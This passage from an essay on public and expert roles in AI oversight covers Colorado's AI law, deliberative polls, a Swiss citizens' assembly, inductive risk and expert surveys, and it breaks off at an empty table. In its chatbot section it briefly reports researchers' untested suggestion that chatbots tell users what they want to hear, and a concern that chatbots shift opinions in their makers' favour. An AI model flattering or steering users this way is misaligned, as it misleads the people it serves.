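The act covered systems that make predictions or decisions about people, rather than chatbots. Participants discussed the use of these systems in workplaces, healthcare and housing, as well as consumer rights and the legal responsibilities of the companies that develop them and those that use them. These topics are much closer to the choices in designing oversight than the usual poll question about whether AI needs regulation. The lab's project page describes the project's design but not the shifts in opinion, which are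 in a separate final report.

The samples are too small to measure those shifts precisely. If a question splits participants evenly, the margin of error is about 6.9 points for the 202 people in the national sample (1.96 × √(0.25/202)) and 13.6 points for the 52 Coloradans. Comparing deliberators with controls adds the controls' uncertainty, so the margin for the difference is about 9 points nationally (√(6.9² + 5.9²)) and 18 in Colorado. If 70% of deliberators and 60% of controls wanted developers to be liable for discrimination, that 10-point difference would be just larger than the national margin but well within Colorado's. Comparing each person's two answers can narrow these margins somewhat, especially on a 0-to-10 scale, but 52 people are still very few for judging what Coloradans want.

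Legislators had already postponed the law's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, as Government Technology reported. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* explains that two attempts to rewrite the law in a 2025 special session had failed over who should be liable. In October, the month of the Stanford deliberation, Governor Jared Polis formed a hand-picked working group. It met in private, and business and technology groups often formed one side of the negotiations.

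The group published its recommendations in March 2026. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the original law, told Birkeland that his priority was for consumers to have access to the decision and a chance to correct it (Birkeland, 2026, *AI policy group makes recommendations on implementing state's first-of-its-kind 2024 artificial intelligence law*).

The legislature then replaced the act with a new law, SB 26-189, which keeps some of this. A company must describe an AI system's role within 30 days of a decision against a consumer, according to a summary by the Colorado General Assembly. Consumers can also correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. But the new law imposes no duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and relies on existing discrimination laws instead, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not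 Enough* (2026). It also exempts fraud prevention and many other uses. The final text from the Colorado General Assembly excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review, so the law might not cover a landlord who reads an AI summary of a tenant's file before refusing a flat.

In July 2026 the advocacy groups EPIC, CFA, and Fairplay (2026) urged the state to close what they called "corporate-friendly loopholes" when it writes the detailed rules. The attorney general has until January 1, 2027, to adopt rules on what companies must disclose after an unfavourable decision.

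The lab wanted to consult the public on how to regulate AI, but its description of the project included no obligation for Colorado to respond. The working group could influence the bill far more directly. The participants' views on general questions, such as whether developers should share liability, are still useful to anyone writing a similar law. Their views on the details of the 2024 act have probably lost much of their value along with the act.

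### Six companies ask about AI agents

In November 2025 the same lab ran a forum on AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf, such as by making a purchase. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from the United States and India took part, and that the lab collaborated with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy.

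Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to risky uses if the agent protected their privacy and needed approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that they consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. In both countries, they preferred agents that adapt to local culture, as long as the agents ask users about their norms instead of guessing from their location or language.

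Meta lists two guiding questions for the forum: how people should use AI agents, and where users see the most value in them. Neither is about who should check the companies. The published findings don't show whether a participant who wants an agent to ask before it spends money would be content with a button that the company adds voluntarily, or would want a law that requires the button and an inspector who tests it.

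The companies responded warmly but vaguely. Meta said public consultation helps firms understand what people expect from AI agents, and that it hoped the forum would be a blueprint for more. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underscored the importance of the company's "key focus areas". Neither account mentions a product or policy that any of the six firms changed because of the forum. Results that confirm what a company was already doing may still be accurate, but they give outsiders little reason to think a less welcome answer would have changed anything.

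### Forty citizens in Switzerland

The members of a citizens' assembly write their own recommendations, which takes longer. In November 2025 the Swiss technical university EPFL held an assembly of 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland, who met for four days over two weekends. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the selection of members in detail.

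The Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random, and 734 people completed a questionnaire about AI. Of these, 177 said they were interested and available. The organisers then drew 40 members by lottery, weighted so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics. They drew a replacement for anyone who dropped out.

So only about one in 40 invited people was willing to take part. The table shows how the volunteers differed from other respondents and how far the weighted lottery corrected for those differences.

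| | Answered the survey (734) | Volunteered (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8 to 10 on a 0-to-10 scale) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Lives in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The differences on education and politics are fairly small. But the table starts with people who had already answered a survey about AI, and nine in ten of the people invited to take it did not respond. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who felt unfamiliar with it. Weighting by education can't fully correct for this, because a graduate who volunteers to spend four days on AI may think about it differently from a graduate who ignored the invitation.

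The four days went as follows:

- On the first day, members agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introductory lecture on AI and met two members of the national parliament.
- On the second, they questioned more experts and sorted their concerns into eight clusters.
- On the third, they cut these to five issues, and a small group wrote objectives for each.
- On the fourth, the groups drafted proposals. The whole assembly debated them, settled some disagreements by vote and edited the text on a large screen.

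The final list had 20 proposals, including a label for work made by humans and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. Two would create institutions to govern AI. A federal office would define and carry out national strategy, and an independent audit body would check whether AI providers and users follow good practice.

In the earlier survey, 31% of respondents said the Swiss government should bear the main responsibility for governing AI, 17% said independent bodies, and 27% didn't know. Because respondents could give only one answer, government and independent experts appeared as alternatives. The assembly gave them different jobs, but didn't specify in its proposal who would appoint or pay the auditors, or what would happen when they found a problem.

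The assembly also can't show how much deliberation changed its members' minds. It had no control group, and the survey and the proposals covered different questions. In an exit survey, 39 members reported becoming more favourable towards AI on average, but people can misremember what they thought two weeks earlier.

EPFL calls the proposals a working basis for academic, institutional and political debate, and plans to publicise them. The report doesn't mention any public authority promising to respond to them.

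### Why opinions move

Deliberation leads more people to form an opinion. Goyal and colleagues report the share of "no opinion" answers in two forums that Stanford ran with Meta, the 2022 metaverse forum and a 2023 forum on generative AI.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, deliberators | 7.3% | 3.3% | −4.0 |
| 2022, control group | 9.4% | 7.6% | −1.8 |
| 2023, deliberators | 9.2% | 5.9% | −3.3 |
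| 2023, control group | 8.3% | 8.2% | −0.1 |

Deliberation reduced "no opinion" answers by 2 to 3 points relative to the control group. The reduction was modest partly because so few people had given that answer to begin with.

People also learn facts. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) cites research on earlier deliberative polls, including a Danish one on the euro, that measured gains in knowledge. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, by Fishkin and his colleagues, reports a 2021 poll in which 962 Americans deliberated about climate and energy while 661 served as controls. The deliberators' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 proposals. On many issues, support for climate action among Republicans rose from around 35% to 55% or more, and Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear power plants. Participants who started with the most conservative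 views on climate policy also showed the largest increase in agreement with factual statements about climate change. This is what one would expect if learning changed their policy views, although both could have changed for some other reason.

Averages may not show whether individuals reconsidered or everyone drifted the same way, so Goyal and colleagues checked how often people kept their places relative to each other. They used Kendall's τ, which equals 1 if everyone keeps the same rank and about 0 if the second ranking is unrelated to the first. For any two participants, there is a (1 + τ)/2 chance that the one who was keener on a proposal at the start is still keener at the end. In the 2023 forum, the typical τ was 0.327 for deliberators (a 66% chance) and 0.385 for controls (69%).

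Deliberation thus reshuffled opinions more than simply asking twice, and it did so on 41 of 44 questions. The 69% is more surprising, because it means that the order of two people reversed almost a third of the time even without any briefing or discussion. Pure chance would reverse it half the time. This supports the suspicion that many first answers to questions about AI are unstable. It also means that most of the reshuffling among deliberators would have happened without deliberation.

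Discussion can also increase disagreement. In the 2022 forum, disagreement grew on 28 of 71 questions among deliberators but on only 2 among controls. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that participants just conform to the group.

Goyal and colleagues also studied which kinds of argument accompany changes of mind. They used data from a 2021 event run with 38 US colleges, in which 617 people in 116 groups discussed political reform, climate and economic policy. An AI model rated 6,232 statements on support for the proposal (0 to 2), novelty (1 to 5) and how well the speaker justified them (1 to 5).

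Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it, and the link was stronger where speakers justified what they said. In the statistical model, a difference in support between two similar groups goes with this difference in opinion change on the 0-to-10 scale:

difference in opinion change = difference in support × (1.60 + 0.47 × J)

J is the groups' average justification score minus the overall average. If one group's statements are half a point more supportive, its opinion shifts by an extra 0.8 points when justification is average, and by just over 1 point when it is one point above average. Novel arguments had no clear effect. People who said nothing about a proposal also shifted their opinions with their group, but less.

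Goyal and colleagues stress that the links aren't necessarily causal, so they don't establish that good reasons win people over. Some groups may have both voiced more support and changed their ratings because the briefing paper had already convinced them. Statements also scored highly for justification if they included "examples or anecdotes", so a vivid story about a man whom an algorithm wrongly refused a loan would count as well justified, even if such cases were extremely rare.

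### Talking to a chatbot instead

If people change their minds because they hear arguments, those arguments may not need to come from other citizens. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with 4,088 Americans and 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, including the US part of Meta's 2023 forum. Participants rated proposals on one of 12 topics, talked to one of six AI models and then rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed the topic of the proposals, and the rest discussed travel. Conversations about the proposals' topic lasted 10 minutes on average.

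On average, people's ratings changed by 0.94 points out of 10 on political questions and 1.30 points on questions about chatbots. The proposals that gained or lost support tended to be the ones that had done so in the deliberative polls. The group that discussed travel showed no such pattern, so simply using a chatbot or answering twice doesn't explain it. The six models had similar effects, even though participants found some much more enjoyable than others.

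A short conversation therefore seems to reproduce part of the effect of hours of deliberation, which suggests that arguments and information cause much of the change, whoever supplies them. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls and did not shrink after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that chatbots are more likely than political opponents to tell users what they want to hear. Software may have trouble replacing the experience of meeting someone who disagrees.

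*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes another experiment, in which one of three groups of participants reflected with an AI guide before group discussion. People in that group changed their minds earlier, but by the end all three groups had moved by practically the same amount (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79). Some of what people gain from discussion may therefore come from having a reason to stop and think.

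Replacing citizens with AI agents has worked badly so far. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had AI agents, built from the records of real survey respondents, debate whether South Korea should finish two nuclear reactors, as a real panel did in 2017. Among real participants who took a side, support for finishing them rose from 57% to 59%. In four versions of the simulation, support started between 29% and 70%, but all four ended with a majority against finishing the reactors, the opposite of the real panel's conclusion.

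Hewitt and colleagues are especially concerned about shifts that benefit a model's maker, and this risk is most obvious when the topic is AI oversight.

### Better evidence of what?

Whether people's views after deliberation are better evidence than their initial views depends on what a government wants to predict. Suppose half the public would let companies pick their own AI auditors, but support falls to 30% among people who spend a weekend learning how auditing works. 50% would be the better forecast for a referendum next week, because most voters won't spend a weekend learning about it. If the government wants to know what people would accept once they understood the arrangement, 30% is probably closer.

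Preferences formed this way may also last. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* followed participants in the climate poll until the congressional elections a year later. Among people who considered climate the most important issue for their vote, deliberators were about 10 points more likely than controls to support Democratic control of Congress. Among those who considered it unimportant, deliberators were less likely than controls to do so. There was no such pattern for crime, which nobody had deliberated about. Deliberation therefore seems to have strengthened the link between people's priorities and their votes. This conclusion is tentative because participants stated their priorities after deliberating, which may have changed who considered climate important.

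Hewitt and colleagues warn that old deliberative polls can become invalid as facts and attitudes change, especially on fast-moving topics like AI. The conclusions people reached in 2023 about chatbots that answer questions may be a poor guide to their views on agents that spend their money.

### Who writes the briefing?

In the climate poll, almost all the changes were towards doing more about climate change. Defenders of the method can attribute this to the facts, while critics can attribute it to the briefing paper. The poll can't show which explanation is right, because every deliberator got the same materials. Hewitt and colleagues accept that no process is free of bias, since experts have to choose what goes into the briefing.

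The Swiss assembly shows how a well-meaning host can shape the outcome. EPFL's AI centre organised the assembly and co-funded it with a foundation, and the centre's Marcel Salathé gave the introductory lecture, which covered Swiss AI initiatives. One of the assembly's proposals was lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example. In the earlier survey, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Assembly members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They may have been right, but participants who get most of their information from one institution aren't well placed to notice what it left out.

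This problem is sharper in company-run forums. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines the purpose, design and outcomes of projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta has sponsored forums particularly often. Its 2023 forum had 1,545 participants in four countries, according to Stanford CDDRL, which houses the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab's *AI Wearables* describes another with 550 people in the United States and India. The main difficulty is that the sponsor has a say in the subject, even when independent academics make the briefing fair. For example, a balanced discussion of how a chatbot should cite its sources would not reveal whether participants think the government should license the company.

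Public sponsors can steer a process too. For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) observed a European Commission panel on virtual worlds in 2023 and a Belgian panel on AI in 2024. Both included trade-show-style demonstrations of the technology. Petit and Oleart argue that the panels were "citizenwashing", meaning that they created the appearance of public involvement without seriously considering what people said. They found that the recommendations largely matched existing EU plans to invest in digital technology and work with private companies.

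Petit and Oleart acknowledge that agreement with existing policy isn't a fault in itself, since citizens might like the policy. They argue that large technology companies had already shaped that policy. But they didn't observe a comparable panel with different briefings, so their evidence can't show what the same citizens would have recommended after hearing mainly from, say, trade unions and privacy campaigners.

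Organisers could test this by randomly splitting participants into two halves and giving each half a briefing from an opposing side, with both briefings checked for factual errors. That needs a much larger sample than most deliberative polls have. If the 202 people in the Colorado deliberation had been split into halves of 101, the margin of error for the difference would have been about 14 points. To detect a 5-point effect, each half would need nearly 770 people.

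Agenda control is easier to reduce. The sponsor can let participants add questions, as assemblies often do, or let someone else choose the topic. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes an assembly on high-risk AI, organised by a research team, in which 40 US residents deliberated for eight days. Researchers also have interests, but they aren't the ones an AI regulator would inspect.

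### Lafont's objection

Cristina Lafont raises a philosophical objection that applies even to a large, unbiased and independently funded deliberation. Petit and Oleart quote her as writing, "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." A random sample can claim to speak for the public because it resembles the public, but it stops resembling the public if its members change their minds by deliberating. Many people who didn't take part will disagree with the result, and they haven't heard the reasons that persuaded the members. Asking them to accept it anyway means asking for blind deference, which Lafont considers incompatible with self-government.

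The objection creates a dilemma for anyone who cites an assembly as the voice of the people. An ordinary poll would have been enough if deliberation changed nothing, but if it changed members' views a lot, the assembly no longer holds the views of the people.

Fishkin and his colleagues give three replies in *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*:

- The result shows what the whole public would think under good conditions, and that public includes the people who weren't selected.
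- Journalists and advocates can bring the participants' reasons to everyone else, who can then judge them.
- Organisers can bring far more people into deliberations of their own. Software that moderates small groups makes this cheaper, and Fishkin and Bruce Ackerman once proposed a national Deliberation Day before elections.

Appealing to what the public would think is a good answer to a question about evidence, but Lafont's question is about authority. Someone who would agree with a rule after studying it hasn't agreed to it, just as a patient who would consent to an operation if she understood it still has to be asked. Publicity fits Lafont's ideal better because it lets people make up their own minds, but Fishkin and his colleagues concede that hearing about other people's deliberations may have little effect on highly polarised issues. Mass participation would answer Lafont most fully.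 But if only one invited Swiss resident in 40 would give up four days for AI, it's hard to imagine most of a country giving up even an afternoon online. AI would also be competing with every other issue that deserves the same treatment.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, a leading champion of citizens' assemblies, goes further in *Open Democracy* (2020). She argues that choosing representatives by lottery is democratic because everyone has the same chance of being picked, while elections favour people who are already prominent and confident. On this view, people who weren't picked are in much the same position as voters whose parliament passes a law they haven't read. Landemore also wants assemblies to be open to outside ideas, so that the rest of the public can take part.

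The comparison with parliament has two weaknesses. Voters can remove legislators, but they can't remove an assembly that has already disbanded. And because so few people can or want to accept an invitation, giving everyone an equal chance of being invited doesn't give them an equal chance of serving. Both weaknesses are serious if the assembly makes the final decision, but much less so if it advises a legislature that has to explain itself to voters.

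Lafont's objection also applies to how AI rules are usually written. Most Coloradans heard none of the arguments in the governor's working group, and its members were not chosen by lottery. If people have no reason to defer to 40 randomly chosen citizens who publish their proposals, they have no better reason to defer to a hand-picked group that meets in private.

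## Which parts of oversight design should be left to experts?

Experts may seem to deserve more deference than a citizens' assembly or a governor's working group, because they know more about AI. Under the usual proposal, the public sets the ends of oversight, such as how safe AI should be, and experts choose the means, such as which tests to run.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, keeps to questions that should be left to experts. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel, but the panel gave only technical feedback, and neither it nor the report endorses any particular policy.

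### Ends and means

Some choices are easy to sort into technical questions and value judgments. Biologists and people who test models should decide whether a test can show that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, since a poll on it would mostly collect guesses. Whether to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster in return for faster medical research is a value judgment, and a biologist has no special standing to make it.

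Other choices are harder to assign. Suppose a regulator has to decide how high a model can score on a weapons test before the company must hold it back. The regulator needs to know what the scores mean and how bad it would be to set the limit too high or too low. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) separates limits on risk from limits on what a model can do. It recommends using risk limits to help set capability limits, but not to determine them, partly because estimating risks from AI is extremely hard and partly because choosing an acceptable level of risk involves "thorny normative trade-offs".

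People also care about the methods of oversight, apart from how well they work. Many people would object to overseers reading users' private conversations, even if that were the best way to catch misuse. Definitions can also depend on values. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that definitions of artificial general intelligence favour some goals, tasks and beings over others, so social and political values should influence which definition we accept. A law covering AI that can do most paid work would apply to different systems than a law covering AI that can deceive people.

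### False alarms and missed dangers

The cutoff on the weapons test is an example of what philosophers call inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gives the classic argument:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough.
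3. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is a value judgement.
5. Therefore, making value judgements is part of a scientist's job.

In Rudner's example, we should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Suppose a regulator tests 100 AI models, 10 of which could help make a weapon. With a strict cutoff, the test flags 9 of those 10, along with 18 harmless models. With a lenient cutoff, it flags 6 of the 10 and only 2 harmless ones. The strict cutoff catches 3 more dangerous models but also raises 16 more false alarms. It is therefore better only if missing a dangerous model is more than 16/3 (about 5.3) times as bad as holding back a harmless one, and skill at testing models isn't enough to settle that.

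The same reasoning applies to a single model. If p is the probability that it is dangerous, M the cost of releasing a dangerous model and F the cost of holding back a harmless one, the regulator should hold it back when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If M is 9 times F, the regulator should hold back any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If M is 99 times F, the limit is 1%. Two testers who agree that the chance is 5% can therefore disagree about whether to release the model without disagreeing about any fact.

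Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, points out that institutions already choose which errors to tolerate. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Value judgements can also enter much earlier, when scientists record their data. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats different doses of dioxin for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Maine weakened its water-quality standards based on one of these re-evaluations, which industry had sponsored.

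AI testers face the same problem when they grade a model's answers. It may be unclear whether an answer about growing a virus counts as dangerous help, and a grader who marks every such answer as harmless will make the model look safer than a grader who marks them all as dangerous.

### Could experts just report the odds?

The main reply to Rudner is that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) argues that their job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave decisions to others. On this view, a tester who finds that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous should report that figure, and the government should decide whether it is too high.

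Rudner had anticipated this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and so still has to make a value judgement. Douglas agrees and adds that scientists often can't estimate how much an early choice of method affected the final result.

Rudner's answer seems too quick, because a tester can report 5% as a best guess without treating it as settled, and can give a range. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics were right about Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for practical reasons, including the form in which scientists have to report results to policymakers. For instance, a tester with only a vague sense of the danger may have to tick "low" or "moderate" on an official form, and can reasonably consider which mistake would be worse.

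The philosopher Gregor Betz thinks advisers can avoid value judgements by hedging, and cites the UN's climate panel (IPCC) as proof. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that even this panel has to translate its findings for policymakers. *To hedge or not to hedge* suggests a middle course, in which experts hedge when a plain claim would depend on standards that the public doesn't widely share. The idea that science should be free of values has lost support among philosophers since 2000, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026).

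For AI oversight, Jeffrey's advice is still mostly right. Testers can publish the results at several cutoffs, list the borderline answers and let an accountable body choose one. That body then makes the biggest value judgement, which is how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. Testers will still make hundreds of smaller ones, since no legislature can grade every answer. Douglas thinks scientists should make such judgements themselves, but openly, so that others can challenge them.

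### Does knowing more give anyone the right to decide?

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund warns against what he calls the expert/boss fallacy, the inference from "she knows better" to "she should be in charge". A doctor may know what a patient should eat, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to dictate the patient's diet. Estlund adds that people could reasonably suspect any proposed group of rulers of having biases that cancel out the benefit of its knowledge.

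Estlund's objection is about where authority comes from. It counts against AI specialists who claim power over strangers just because they understand the models, but not against voters or their representatives assigning tasks to experts.

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Philip Kitcher gives the public a larger role in science itself. Under his ideal of "well-ordered science", scientists would study the questions that people with a full range of views would choose together, after learning from experts what is possible and from each other what they need. Kitcher rejects a simple vote on research because most voters don't know the options.

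The ideal matters for AI because inspectors can use only the tests that someone has developed. If companies fund most of the research on testing, there may be good tests for cyberattacks and none for the harms that worry warehouse workers. But nobody can observe what ideally informed people would choose, so someone has to guess. If experts make that guess, the public may have a formal role but no real influence.

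Zeynep Pamuk, in *Politics and Expertise* (2021), worries more about experts who settle their disagreements in private and present the public with a consensus. She proposes a science court, where experts argue opposing positions before a jury of citizens, who then decide the policy. A dispute about the cutoff on a weapons test would suit this format well, because each side would have an incentive to expose the value judgements in the other's numbers. But a company with a billion-dollar product at stake could hire the most persuasive experts, and always hearing two sides can make an issue seem controversial even when one side has a weak case.

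### Central banks and drug regulators

The best case for leaving decisions to experts comes from independent bodies that elected politicians create and then leave alone. In Britain, the government sets an inflation target and a Bank of England committee sets interest rates, because a politician might cut rates before an election and let inflation rise afterward. An AI regulator might need similar protection, since a minister could be tempted to waive a test for a national company that is falling behind a foreign rival.

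This arrangement also answers Estlund, since Parliament gave the Bank its powers and can take them back. But it relies on an outcome everyone can see. Statisticians publish inflation every month, and if it misses the target by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor has to explain why in a public letter. There is no monthly figure for the risk of an AI catastrophe, so a bad AI regulator could look just like a good one for years.

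Drug regulators are a closer comparison, because they judge a product before it goes on sale, using evidence from the company that wants to sell it. They also regularly face inductive risk. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because the public hears about a harmful drug that reaches the market but rarely notices the people who died waiting for a good one.

During the AIDS epidemic, patients argued that the US Food and Drug Administration was making this mistake. Activists protested at its headquarters in 1988, and in 1992 the agency created a faster approval route for drugs against serious diseases. Reviewers knew more than most patients about how to run a trial, but patients knew how the wait was harming them. The case supports giving affected people a say in how to weigh the two kinds of error, even when experts do the testing.

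It doesn't show that the public would want AI regulators to move faster. A dying patient who takes an unproven drug accepts the risk personally, but a company that releases an unproven model imposes much of the risk on others.

### What experts agree on

An early survey of specialists, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), found broad agreement on what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. In April and May 2023, the researchers invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society to take part. The 51 who replied (55%) rated 50 statements, and on average 85% agreed with each one. Agreement reached 98% for seven practices, including third-party audits of models and tests for dangerous capabilities.

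The survey is now mainly of historical interest. When it came out, OpenAI had announced plans for outside audits, but Schuett and colleagues found no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. All three developers, or their parent companies, have since promised such audits under the White House Accord.

Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement. People can agree that audits should happen while disagreeing about whether a public agency or the companies should pick the auditors. Many respondents also answered "I don't know" about some of the practices, including about a quarter on whether companies should use standard frameworks for managing risk across the whole organisation.

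A newer and larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, they saw the others' ratings and reasons and could change their own. This method is called a Delphi study. Participants are anonymous, which is meant to stop them from simply following the most senior person.

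On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21% if organisations and governments carried on as before, and at 12% if they made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. They considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable to AI risks. They gave most responsibility for dealing with those risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

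These seemingly factual estimates depend on a definition of catastrophe that includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Someone who thinks a million deaths are far worse than a $100 billion loss can't tell from the 21% how likely each is. The researchers first set the financial limit at $10 billion, then raised it because some AI risks were already causing more damage than that each year. They acknowledge that the different harms at each level might not be equivalent.

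Saeri and colleagues asked the panel who should be responsible, a question of ends that they describe as largely normative. They didn't ask about means, the more technical question of which safeguards would work.

### Experts and the public on the same questions

The most direct comparison of public and expert views is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, Pew asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts many of the same questions. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

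| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Worry more that regulation will be too weak than too strong | 56% | about 60% |
| Have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Are highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Are highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Are highly concerned about lost jobs | 25% | 56% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |

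The experts and the public had similar views on regulation but disagreed widely about who would gain from AI. A legislator who asked only these experts would therefore have heard roughly the public's view on whether to regulate, but might have put much less effort into protecting jobs.

The experts were, however, more likely than the public to expect AI to leave fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% compared with 33%). They may therefore be less concerned partly because job losses matter less to people who don't expect to suffer them.

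Another survey found a wider gap on regulation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about AI that can perceive and feel. The median respondent in each group gave 2050 as the year by which such AI would be 50% likely to exist. But 66% of the public wanted governments to regulate it now, compared with 41% of researchers, and 41% of the public thought developers should never build it, compared with 17% of researchers.

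Differences in when people expected the technology don't explain why the groups disagreed on policy. The disagreement is partly about facts as well as values, since the public was also more likely to think that AI with feelings would be more dangerous to humanity (59% to 46%). It concerns an unusual kind of AI, so the gap may be smaller for rules on ordinary models.

### Knowledge or selection?

Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they would have disagreed had the claim been false. Survey organisers can produce agreement through their choice of whom to invite. If 60% of specialists support a practice, and supporters are three times as likely as opponents to be invited, then about 82% of those invited will support it ((3 × 60) / (3 × 60 + 40)).

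Non-response is a fairly small problem for the 2023 survey. Even if all 41 people who didn't reply opposed outside audits, 50 of the 92 people invited (54%) would still have been in favour. The selection of those 92 is a bigger problem, because Schuett and colleagues chose them and concede that the list probably leaned towards people they knew. They suggest including specialists in aviation and nuclear safety next time. This would be a good test, because if those specialists also favoured a practice, its support would be less likely to come from the respondents all belonging to the same small field.

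Self-selection matters more in the Delphi study. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 20% completed the survey. The remaining participants came through professional networks or volunteered. Saeri and colleagues warn that such volunteers may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists often give much higher odds of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records.

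The mix of men and women in a survey of experts can change the overall result. Among the experts Pew surveyed, 63% of men but 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of these experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%.

Employers matter too. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), the Pew researchers report that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. Company staff may know more about how careful their colleagues are, or they may be reluctant to think badly of them. In the 2023 survey, staff at AI companies were more supportive of the 50 practices overall than academics were. But they were cooler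 on notifying a government body before releasing a powerful model, with an average of 0.5 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.5 among academics. The groups were too small for this difference to be statistically significant, but it is what one would expect if companies like good practices more when no official is watching. (Experts may also shade their answers to influence a decision.)

Experts' financial interests are easiest to suspect when a rule would make their work slower or more expensive. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. Among practitioners, 31% thought companies should be able to train models on copyrighted work without consent, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin raise the possibility of a conflict of interest, since faster research can mean better pay and promotion.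 However, 64% of practitioners opposed the practice, so any such interest didn't determine most practitioners' views. The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through social media and university mailing lists, so the exact figures don't describe either group as a whole.

Experts can have blind spots even without a financial interest. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, cite earlier research in which experts were especially tolerant of risks from technology in their own field. In their own survey, 425 students who had just taken a graduate AI course were more supportive of using AI than the public was, but no more supportive of regulating it. Knowledge alone may not explain this, since Lundgren and Tallberg found in the seven-country experiment that people who knew more about AI were more in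 favour of regulating it. However, well-off professionals put less weight on safety than others did.

Asking experts for facts that others can check helps guard against both blind spots and strategic answers. For instance, a regulator could ask how often two auditors testing the same model would reach different conclusions, rather than whether companies should allow outside audits. Experts whose answers prove accurate deserve more trust on later questions.

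### Sorting the choices

The table rates eight choices by how much each depends on facts, values and acceptance. Acceptance here means whether the people bound by a choice will obey it and whether the public will keep it in place. The ratings are rough judgements, and new evidence could change them. For example, if every plausible test gave the same result for every model, the choice of cutoff would hardly matter.

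| Choice | Facts | Values | Acceptance | Whose input it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
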